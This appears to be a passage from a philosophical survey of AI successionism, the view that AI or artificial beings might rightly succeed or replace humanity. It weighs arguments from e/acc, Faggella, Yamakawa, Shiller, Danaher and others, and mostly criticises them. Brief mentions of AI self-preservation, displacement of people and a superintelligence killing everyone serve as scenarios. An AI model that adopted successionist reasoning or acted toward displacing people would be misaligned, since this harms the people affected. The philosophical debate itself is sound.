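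Valuing things for turning free energy into entropy has strange results. Setting fire to the forester's valley would do it much faster than looking after her oaks. A defender could say that a growing civilisation will use far more energy in the long run than any fire. But a hospital and a heater that draw the same power would still count as equally valuable.

Verdon seems to recognise that physics alone doesn't establish what is valuable. Vox reports that he calls e/acc a "meta-religion" and speaks of "having faith" in the universe's drive towards greater intelligence. This faith supplies the missing evaluative premise, but only for those who share it. He also writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which permits replacing humans but doesn't require it.

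Many of e/acc's admirers may not want replacement. The investor Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints" in a manifesto, but he also wrote there, in a passage Kulveit quotes, that people "will always be the masters of technology". Someone who believes that hopes for faster growth under human control.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, a market researcher who organised the New York symposium, thinks that only some AIs should take over. In his notes to the interview *Joscha Bach*, he asks which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He requires a *worthy successor* to be conscious and to keep extending the powers of life. He calls these powers *potentia*, a word that Spinoza also used, and includes among them whatever helps living things to persist, from claws to science. His interview with Robert Wright (2026) also covers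 kinds of succession to avoid.

Others make consciousness a condition too. The cosmologist Martin Rees, whom Faggella interviewed in *Martin Rees*, sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence. The episode's title sums up his view as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, writes that it might be a total loss if consciousness permanently disappeared from the universe. He would also accept AIs more readily if they were clearly many distinct individuals.

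At the symposium, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He said consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and AI might carry it much further than people could, with kinds of bliss and moral value nobody can now imagine. He asked whether people shouldn't let AI do so.

One torch can light another without going out, so Faggella's image supports adding conscious machines to the world, not replacing people with them. He has also described a future intelligence as above humans in the way humans are above rodents, but people who think they matter more than rodents don't usually conclude that there should be no rodents.

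If nobody can imagine these values, it is also hard to see how anyone could know that they would be better than the ones people have. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* goes too far when it claims that people can't make moral judgements about inhuman futures at all, since a future full of creatures in agony would be bad whatever kind of creatures they were. But people could reasonably ask for more than a promise of unknown bliss before giving anything up for it.

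Faggella's two conditions also leave out how a successor treats others. A conscious empire that grew more capable every year and enjoyed tormenting its prisoners would satisfy both. If he added a condition against cruelty, consciousness and growing powers would no longer be enough. He might say instead that powers matter because they keep consciousness going through disasters. In that case the powers are valuable as a means, and consciousness is what matters in itself.

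Samuel attacks the idea of a cosmic ranking. She argues that a more valuable species would have to be more valuable *to* someone, and "we're valuable to us". This explains why people needn't justify their existence by a cosmic standard, but it doesn't entitle them to ignore everyone else, because any group could say the same, including one that kept slaves. A father may save his own child before a stranger's, but he may not harm the stranger's child to get his own into a better school. Similarly, Samuel's reply supports people who refuse to step aside, but it wouldn't justify mistreating conscious machines that already existed.

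Samuel also isn't satisfied with a defence of humans exactly as they are. Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* calls on people "to remain profoundly human" in the age of AI. Samuel objects that humans have always changed, and gives the examples of farming, which reshaped their jaws, and algorithms, which are now reshaping their attention. She wants a humanism that offers a way to decide which changes to accept.

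### Yamakawa and the survival of intelligence

Survival is part of Faggella's second condition and the whole basis of an argument by the Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa. In *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (2024), he argues that a society of digital beings could sustain life, in a broad sense, for longer than human society could. He reasons that human technology is becoming powerful enough for people to destroy themselves, and that digital beings might be better at coordinating their aims. The argument rests on self-persistence, but it requires only that a society and its line of descent persist, not any individual human or digital being.

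A reader who commented on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* similarly argues that if there are many easy ways to destroy civilisation, people will find one before long, with or without powerful AI. An AI much more capable than people would probably want to protect itself and be good at it. The reader concludes that the realistic choice is between a future in which at least AI survives and one in which no intelligence is left in the solar system.

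Both arguments depend on what people want to survive. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chances are as follows:

| What survives | Without powerful AI | With powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, with or without AI | 60% | 30% |
| AI alone | 0% | 60% |
| Nothing intelligent | 40% | 10% |

According to the table, building powerful AI raises the chance that something intelligent survives from 60 to 90 per cent, but halves the chance that humans do. Someone who wants something intelligent to survive should therefore build it, and someone who wants humans to survive should not, even if they agree about every figure. Whether a purely digital society would carry on what people value about human life is a separate question.

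Yamakawa's forecast is also uncertain, because digital beings might fight one another. Bostrom's example of unconscious agents shows that a society could last a long time without anyone in it to benefit. Even if Yamakawa is right about how long a digital society would last, his argument is a better case for keeping digital beings as a backup in case humanity dies out than for letting them take over while humanity survives.

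### Shiller and better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller doesn't need successors to last longer, reproduce or improve. His paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues from how good their lives would be:

1. If people can give future generations a much better world at a small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do it.
2. People may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and mental traits they choose.
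3. Those creatures could have much better lives than humans do.
4. So people should arrange their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to the creatures.

People could make way for artificial successors without killing anyone, by having no more children. Shiller also says clearly what "better" means, while Sutton and e/acc do not. A sentientist who accepts the total view, on which every extra good life makes the world better, will find Shiller's argument hard to dismiss.

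Suppose that Earth can support either ten billion people whose lives are worth 50 each or ten billion artificial creatures whose lives are worth 80 each. On the total view, replacing the people would gain 300 billion. But if the creatures could live on asteroids, where people can't, putting ten billion of them there would gain 800 billion without replacing anyone. Shiller's conclusion therefore depends on a shortage of resources. Once the asteroids were full, however, the total view would still imply that the creatures should be given Earth.

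It would then support replacing the creatures too, as soon as someone designed others whose lives were worth 90. No population would be safe for long, even one that people had died out to make room for. A defender of the total view can accept this and say that each replacement leaves the world better than before. But then the argument doesn't support letting any population keep the world permanently, and a creature that wanted its own children to inherit it would be in the same position as people are now.

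The first premise is also open to doubt. It resembles a parent's duty to leave her children a better world, except that under Shiller's proposal other creatures would live instead of the children. Someone who agrees with Narveson that a possible being's happiness is no reason to create it can accept the parent's duty and reject the premise. Many people would also not regard having no descendants as a small loss.

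The five standards can give different verdicts on the same successor. The table below shows whether each would favour three imaginary ones over humanity.

| Successor | Design | Use of energy | Consciousness and growing powers | Long survival | Better lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfeeling factories that redesign themselves and spread between the stars | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A few contented digital people who never change and die out after 1,000 years | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, if quality counts for more than numbers |
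| A conscious, ever-growing empire that torments its prisoners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the torment outweighs the rest |

The last column is the only one in which everything depends on how well the successors' lives go. AI could therefore be humanity's successor, or even its "worthy successor", without this being good for anyone.

### Why the view spreads

Whether or not successionism is true, Kulveit thinks it spreads because it relieves an uncomfortable tension. Someone who builds AI has probably heard that it could destroy humanity, but she also wants to think well of herself. She may be sad that machines will outdo her at the work she is proud of, though she grew up believing that technology makes life better. An idea will attract her if it lets her see herself as a hero on the right side of history and expect a good future. Kulveit thinks people assemble such ideas from older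 ones, including disgust at human cruelty, the widening of moral concern to new groups and the belief that history has a direction.

An explanation of why people believe something doesn't show that it is false, as several readers pointed out in comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* at LessWrong, an online forum. One thought it bad form to diagnose opponents before answering them, and said that someone could write a very similar essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about that side. Another worried that such explanations would undermine almost any belief. Kulveit answered that successionism is unusual because it doesn't help anyone predict events, control things or cooperate. He added that ethics is so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that hardly any philosophers endorse successionism.

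That reply is only partly convincing. The belief that a crab's pain matters doesn't help anyone predict or control much either, and it may still be true. Shiller is one of the few philosophers who endorse replacement, and his argument needs an answer whatever his motives were. The reader who argued from extinction pointed out that they didn't work in AI and so had no guilty conscience to soothe. Successionists can also explain away their opponents' views, by saying that Metzinger's existence bias makes people cling to survival. Since each side can offer such an explanation of the other, we still have to judge the arguments themselves.

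In an appendix, Kulveit says that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then write as if they had defended the forms that are likely to happen. A defence of Yamakawa's well-coordinated society, for instance, does not justify whatever emerges from a race between companies. Kulveit also warns against mistaking persuasiveness for moral insight, since chatbots have already persuaded some users to campaign for AI rights. He thinks people could become much wiser and should do so before making any decision about succession.

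One commenter thought this last point conceded too much, because even if humans had become as wise as they ever could, most wouldn't want their descendants to dwindle to nothing while AI prospered. Another liked the idea of waiting but thought it unrealistic, because AI is improving so much faster than people are. That may be true, but it's a reason to doubt that people will wait, not that they should. Humanity can still choose succession after waiting, provided it survives, but it can't reverse its own extinction.

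Kulveit also asks what should happen if people don't agree to the replacement. He says most people want their children to inherit the future, so in practice succession would need force or trickery. If nine people in ten agreed to have no more children and the rest refused, Sutton's wish for voluntary change would protect the families who refused, but by Shiller's argument the land they farmed could still support better lives.

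## Whether a successor carries on the life it replaces

Shiller would let those families go on farming. He says his argument doesn't justify forcing replacement on people who don't want it, and he allows that everyone may have a right to choose what kind of children to have. He imagines that each human generation might be much smaller than the one before, and that the last people would have their artificial progeny for company.

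Shiller also challenges sceptics to say what is valuable in people that artificial creatures couldn't replace. Someone who values living things because they keep themselves going can answer that a replacement keeps only itself going. If the forester's oak dies and a healthier one grows in its place, the valley still has an oak, but the first tree has stopped keeping itself going. A successor carries on a life only if something in that life continues, and people disagree about what that has to be.

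### What might have to continue

Imagine a fiddle player with four possible heirs. The first is her granddaughter. The second is a distant descendant with some new letters in its DNA and green skin that lets it feed on sunlight. The third is a colony of robots that mine metal, repair themselves and copy themselves, but care about nothing human. The fourth is a group of household robots that play her tunes and share her values, but need a factory to make their spare parts.

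| What has to continue | Granddaughter | Altered descendant | Robot colony | Household robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The individual | No | No | No | No, unless one could be her |
| The genetic lineage | Yes | Yes, if enough genes remain | No | No |
| Gene and protein chemistry | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The form of organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it makes all its own parts | No |
| Human values and culture | Probably | Perhaps | No | Yes |

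Horrobin's account, on which each person has a drive to continue, fits the first row. By that standard, even a granddaughter doesn't carry on her grandmother's life. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, who favour leaving biological life behind: "First we suffer, then we die." That gives a person a reason to want a sturdier body, but it doesn't obviously justify wanting other, sturdier beings to come next.

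Mautner defends the second and third rows by saying that humans would not become extinct if altered descendants preserved and extended our genes. He must mean the genes of the whole population, because one person's share shrinks quickly. A grandchild has about a quarter of the fiddle player's DNA, and a descendant ten generations on has about a thousandth on average.

The fourth row follows from defining life, as Maturana and Varela did, by how a system works rather than what it is made of. The New Atlantis' *Will AI Be Alive?* draws on Aristotle to argue that intelligent robots would be, "in a partial but real sense, an artificial form of life". Even if the colony carried on life in this sense, it would not carry on *human* life, any more than a jellyfish does.

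### Whether Mautner can exclude robots

Mautner permits enormous changes to living things. People in space might borrow genes from bacteria that resist radiation, grow organs for photosynthesis, or have mechanical organs and brains that connect to computers. He would also allow new amino acids and new DNA bases, as long as genes and proteins kept reproducing each other. But he says replacing humans with robots would eliminate biological life, so control must stay with biological brains.

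Replication alone can't justify this limit, just as it couldn't exclude self-copying programs. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that would follow stored instructions to build another machine, then copy the instructions into it. Genes and proteins do something very similar. If faithful copying is what matters, machines might do it better. A human baby usually has several dozen mutations that neither parent had, whereas a computer can check a copied file against the original and correct the differences.

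The changes Mautner allows make the limit harder to defend. Engineers could replace an organism's amino acids one at a time, then its DNA bases, until it shared none of them with us. Mautner would apparently still count it as life if its genes and proteins reproduced each other. But by then it would share little with us except its way of copying itself, which is much the same as that of von Neumann's machine.

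Mautner could answer that he values "our family" of organic life, but then it is kinship that excludes the robots.

His other reason is that biological brains have a "vested interest" in perpetuating organic life. This argument is about whom to trust, and it assumes that organic life is what people should protect. It is also doubtful, since biological brains have built thousands of nuclear weapons and engineers might be able to design robots that look after organic life. Humans make up only about a ten-thousandth of Earth's living matter, so replacing them wouldn't by itself end organic life. If robots proved better at sending microbes to other stars, Mautner's ethics would seem to favour putting them in charge.

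He could object that nobody can be sure robots would keep doing this, and he refuses to accept even a small danger to all life. But leaving people in charge is dangerous too, so that rule gives no reason to prefer either robots or people.

### Artificial offspring and the collective afterlife

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that biology needn't continue if human values and projects do. He starts from two thought experiments by Samuel Scheffler. In one, you will live a long, normal life, but a catastrophe will kill everyone else thirty days after you die. In the other, all humans become infertile, so nobody dies early, but no more children are born.

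Scheffler thinks most people would despair in both cases, and that much of what they do would seem pointless to them. Someone looking for a cure for cancer, for instance, hopes it will help people after she dies. In the infertility case everybody's friends and children live out their lives, so the despair can't only be fear for them. Scheffler concludes that our lives get much of their meaning from a *collective afterlife*, the lives of the people who come after us.

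Danaher builds on this roughly as follows:

1. The collective afterlife helps to give our present lives meaning.
2. We therefore have reason to pursue projects that make such an afterlife more likely.
3. Artificial offspring with minds and values like ours could provide it, and could do so more reliably than biological children because they would be less fragile.
4. So we have reason to create them.

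Danaher's reason for creating artificial offspring concerns the meaning of *our* lives, not how good the offspring's lives would be. He also says that people can keep having children while they work on artificial offspring. His argument therefore supports adding heirs without removing anyone.

Danaher infers from the infertility case that shared genes don't matter. But the case shows only that people care about human strangers. He later offers a better test, in which the next generation consists entirely of beings like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and a disaster will destroy them thirty days after your death. He expects this prospect to cause similar despair.

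Perhaps it would, but people can mourn something that didn't replace what they had lost before. A more direct test would be to add the androids to the infertility case and ask how much they would comfort the last humans. They might comfort the fiddle player a great deal if they went on playing her tunes, but they would do little for the cancer researcher, because Danaher wants them to be free of human diseases. He makes them hardy so that they can continue our projects, but the hardier they are, the fewer of those projects they will need. He replies that seeking knowledge, making art and relieving suffering don't depend on having a body like ours, which seems true of number theory but less true of singing lullabies.

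The philosopher Mark Johnston objected that Scheffler's view makes life a kind of Ponzi scheme, in which each generation relies on the next to give its life meaning. Danaher thinks artificial offspring would help, because they could travel between stars and last much longer. But if having a last generation would make the scheme fail, delaying that generation by a billion years wouldn't prevent the failure. Danaher claims only that a longer-lasting afterlife would be better.

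He also has to say how anyone would know that the offspring could feel. He answers that we can judge only by behaviour, as we do with other people. But a child also has the same kind of brain as her parents, which is further evidence that she can feel. An android's behaviour would have to make up for the lack of that evidence.

### Robots as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, consider robots as humanity's heirs only if humanity faces extinction. They have in mind a slow disaster, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses, that would leave people time to prepare. The robots could succeed humanity in general, with typical human knowledge and dispositions, or each could copy a particular person.

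Their model for the second kind is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother asks the robot Klara to study her sick daughter, Josie, and take Josie's place if she dies. A real robot might learn someone's voice, tastes and habits, and store their memories as stories, pictures and sounds. This might comfort the mother, but Josie and a perfect imitation of her could exist at the same time, so the imitation's survival wouldn't mean that Josie had survived.

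Lavazza and Vilaça would let a machine-learning algorithm choose whom to copy and which traits to pass on, because they think people would never agree. They suggest non-violence and helpfulness as its goals. These are good choices, but they are moral choices that people would still have to make before the algorithm runs.

They value humans as conscious and rational beings, and accept that unconscious robots would preserve only part of that value. The robots might still behave morally and advance knowledge. They might also restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards creatures like us, in which case they would be preserving the possibility of life more than carrying it on themselves.

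In his reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler worries that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. He also considers the suggestion that a network of these robots might defend itself against a destructive superintelligence, and answers that we would expect such a network to be able to save humanity too. But he grants that prevention may fail, and that it might be irresponsible to have no other plan.

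Whether the insurance is worth buying depends on how much value the heirs would preserve. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, and that the same money could either reduce it to 9 per cent or pay for robot heirs. If the robots would preserve a fraction *f* of what extinction would destroy, the expected gains are

prevention: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

heirs: 0.10 × f

The heirs are a better purchase than the prevention only if *f*, the fraction of the value they would preserve, is more than a tenth. They are worth five times as much as the prevention if they would preserve half of the value, and half as much as the prevention if they would preserve a twentieth.

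Erler gives a reason to think *f* would be small for unconscious robots. He asks how many of us would choose extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking, even if we could use them to become brilliant pianists or finish a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He thinks few would, and he is probably right. The same doubt applies to a world of unconscious robots, however skilled.

Conscious heirs would be worth much more. Erler adds that we might survive as them if they were also psychologically continuous with us, meaning that their memories, beliefs and desires followed on from ours in the right way. He calls this a "benign" extinction, because humanity would disappear but its individual members would not. This outcome would satisfy even someone who cares only about the first row of the earlier table, but only if such continuity is enough for survival. The example of Josie sitting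 with her imitation is a reason to doubt that it is enough.

### Following people and displacing them

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of *going extinct* from the subsequent state of *being extinct*. On what Torres calls *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad, for example because it causes suffering or early deaths. On these views, extinction need not be bad if everyone freely chose to have no children. *Further-loss views* add that the state itself can be bad. Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

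On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, so successors make little difference. If machines kill everyone, worthy successors don't make the deaths any less bad, and if people fade out happily, the lack of successors doesn't matter. On a further-loss view, extinction is also bad because of what is lost, so successors matter if they can replace it. Happy robots could make up for lost happiness. Scheffler also mentions beautiful singing, hilarious jokes and family celebrations, which robots could replace only if they sang, joked and had something like families.

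Definitions of humanity and extinction can obscure whether a successor followed people or displaced them. *Virtue Ethics and Postponing Human Extinction* (2025) counts humanity as extinct only if it disappears forever without leaving any successors. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". By that definition, a superintelligence that killed all eight billion people would not have caused human extinction, because it would itself be part of humanity.

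Displacement can also happen without killing. Machines might outbid people for land and electricity until few couples could afford children. The population would then shrink as gently as in Shiller's proposal, but people would not have chosen it.

### Singer's replaceability argument

Displacing people would be easier to defend if a new life could make up for an old one. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer considers whether this is true of farm animals. A farmer might painlessly kill a happy hen and hatch another, which will be just as happy and would not otherwise have lived. On the total view, the second hen's pleasures make up for those the first hen misses. Singer thought this might be right for animals that have no sense of themselves as existing over time. The argument doesn't justify factory farms, because the hens there are not happy.

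Singer denied that people were replaceable in this way. A woman halfway through building a boat wants to finish it and sail it herself. Killing her thwarts that wish, and creating someone else who wants a boat does not fulfil it. Torres says that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable "containers" of value. On that view, replacing one person with another loses nothing if the value is preserved, but this leaves out the woman's wish to sail the boat herself.

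A utilitarian might ask why a hundred fulfilled wishes in new people shouldn't outweigh the one wish thwarted by killing someone. Singer suggested treating each wish as a debt that fulfilling it merely cancels. Creating people and granting all their wishes would then add nothing, so no number of contented successors could make up for the killing. But almost everyone dies with some wishes unfulfilled, so this view implies that having an ordinary child makes the world worse. Singer recognized this problem, and later came to think that pleasure is what ultimately matters, which makes it harder for him to explain why people aren't replaceable.

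The woman's interest in going on living protects her better if it is a reason not to kill her, and not just one value added to a total. It would then protect her from being replaced by any successor, however happy, and protect self-aware machines from whatever came after them. But it doesn't count against Shiller's gradual succession, because nobody alive has to die for that to happen. It also doesn't protect the oak, because an oak has no wishes. Taylor's respect for each organism does protect the oak, since on his view the good of a second oak does not compensate the first.

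### Partiality to humans

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people may also stand up for humanity as such. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice*, which argues that nothing matters from the point of view of the universe, but that human beings matter more *to us*, and that this is reason enough to stand up for them. Some critics say that being rational or able to feel counts, and being human does not. Williams asks why those properties should count. If they count because we value them, human beings count for the same reason.

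Williams imagines that aliens who are smarter and better than us conclude that the universe would be better off without us. He suspects that people who reject any special concern for humans might end up helping the aliens. He thinks loyalty to one's species is a reason to resist, much as the members of a culture may resist another group that wants to absorb it.

Critics such as Singer call favouring humans speciesism, a prejudice like racism. Williams noted that racists who try to justify themselves usually rely on false claims, about intelligence for example, while people who favour humans seldom offer any further reason. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied that a racist could stop making the false claims and treat race as a basic reason too. Grau answered that Williams was describing how these attitudes work in practice, and that Williams admitted the difference doesn't prove that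 favouring humans isn't a prejudice.

Savulescu is right that racism would be no better without its excuses. But much of what is wrong with racism is what racists do to other people, and we can also judge loyalty to humans by what it leads people to do to others. A couple who have children because they want humanity to go on aren't wronging the aliens, who have no claim to an empty Earth. Like Samuel's defence of people who refuse to step aside, this argument wouldn't excuse mistreating conscious machines. Williams didn't want to excuse cruelty to outsiders either, since he thought people already have reasons to extend their sympathy to other animals.

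The victims' interest in living is enough reason to object to a massacre, even for someone who feels no loyalty to humanity. Loyalty matters more when the succession would be peaceful, because it gives people who feel it a reason to keep humanity going. It gives them no reason to object if robots occupy the planet after a virus has killed everyone.

### Verdicts on three outcomes

The table compares what the main accounts of value imply about three outcomes: successors spread without harming people, they take over after humans have died out from some other cause, or they displace people who want to stay. Each entry gives a verdict and the premise that decides it.

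| What has value | Spread alongside humans | Succession after natural extinction | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-persistence | Good, if new self-maintaining things add value | Good on the same premise, though no human life continues | Bad, if each person's own continuation matters |
| Self-replication | Good, if any replicator counts | Good, if any replicator counts | Good, if only the amount of replication matters |
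| Self-improvement | Good, if the standard of improvement is worth meeting | Good, if the standard is worth meeting | Good, if faster improvement outweighs everything lost |
| Vidal's fitness | Good, if artificial agents count | Good, if artificial agents count | Good or bad, depending on whose fitness counts |
| Organic life (Mautner) | Acceptable, if biological beings keep control | Good only if the successors protect or spread organic life | Bad, if robots have no stake in organic life |
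| Conscious well-being | Good, if the successors feel and adding happy lives is good | Good, if they feel and adding happy lives is good | Good on the total view if they gain more than people lose; bad if people aren't replaceable |
| Human values and culture | Good, if the successors share them | Good, if they share enough of them to carry them on | Bad, if those values include letting living people continue |
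| Humanity, because it is ours (Williams) | Acceptable, if people can still flourish | Neutral, unless people come to see the successors as their own | Bad, if loyalty to humans is a legitimate reason |
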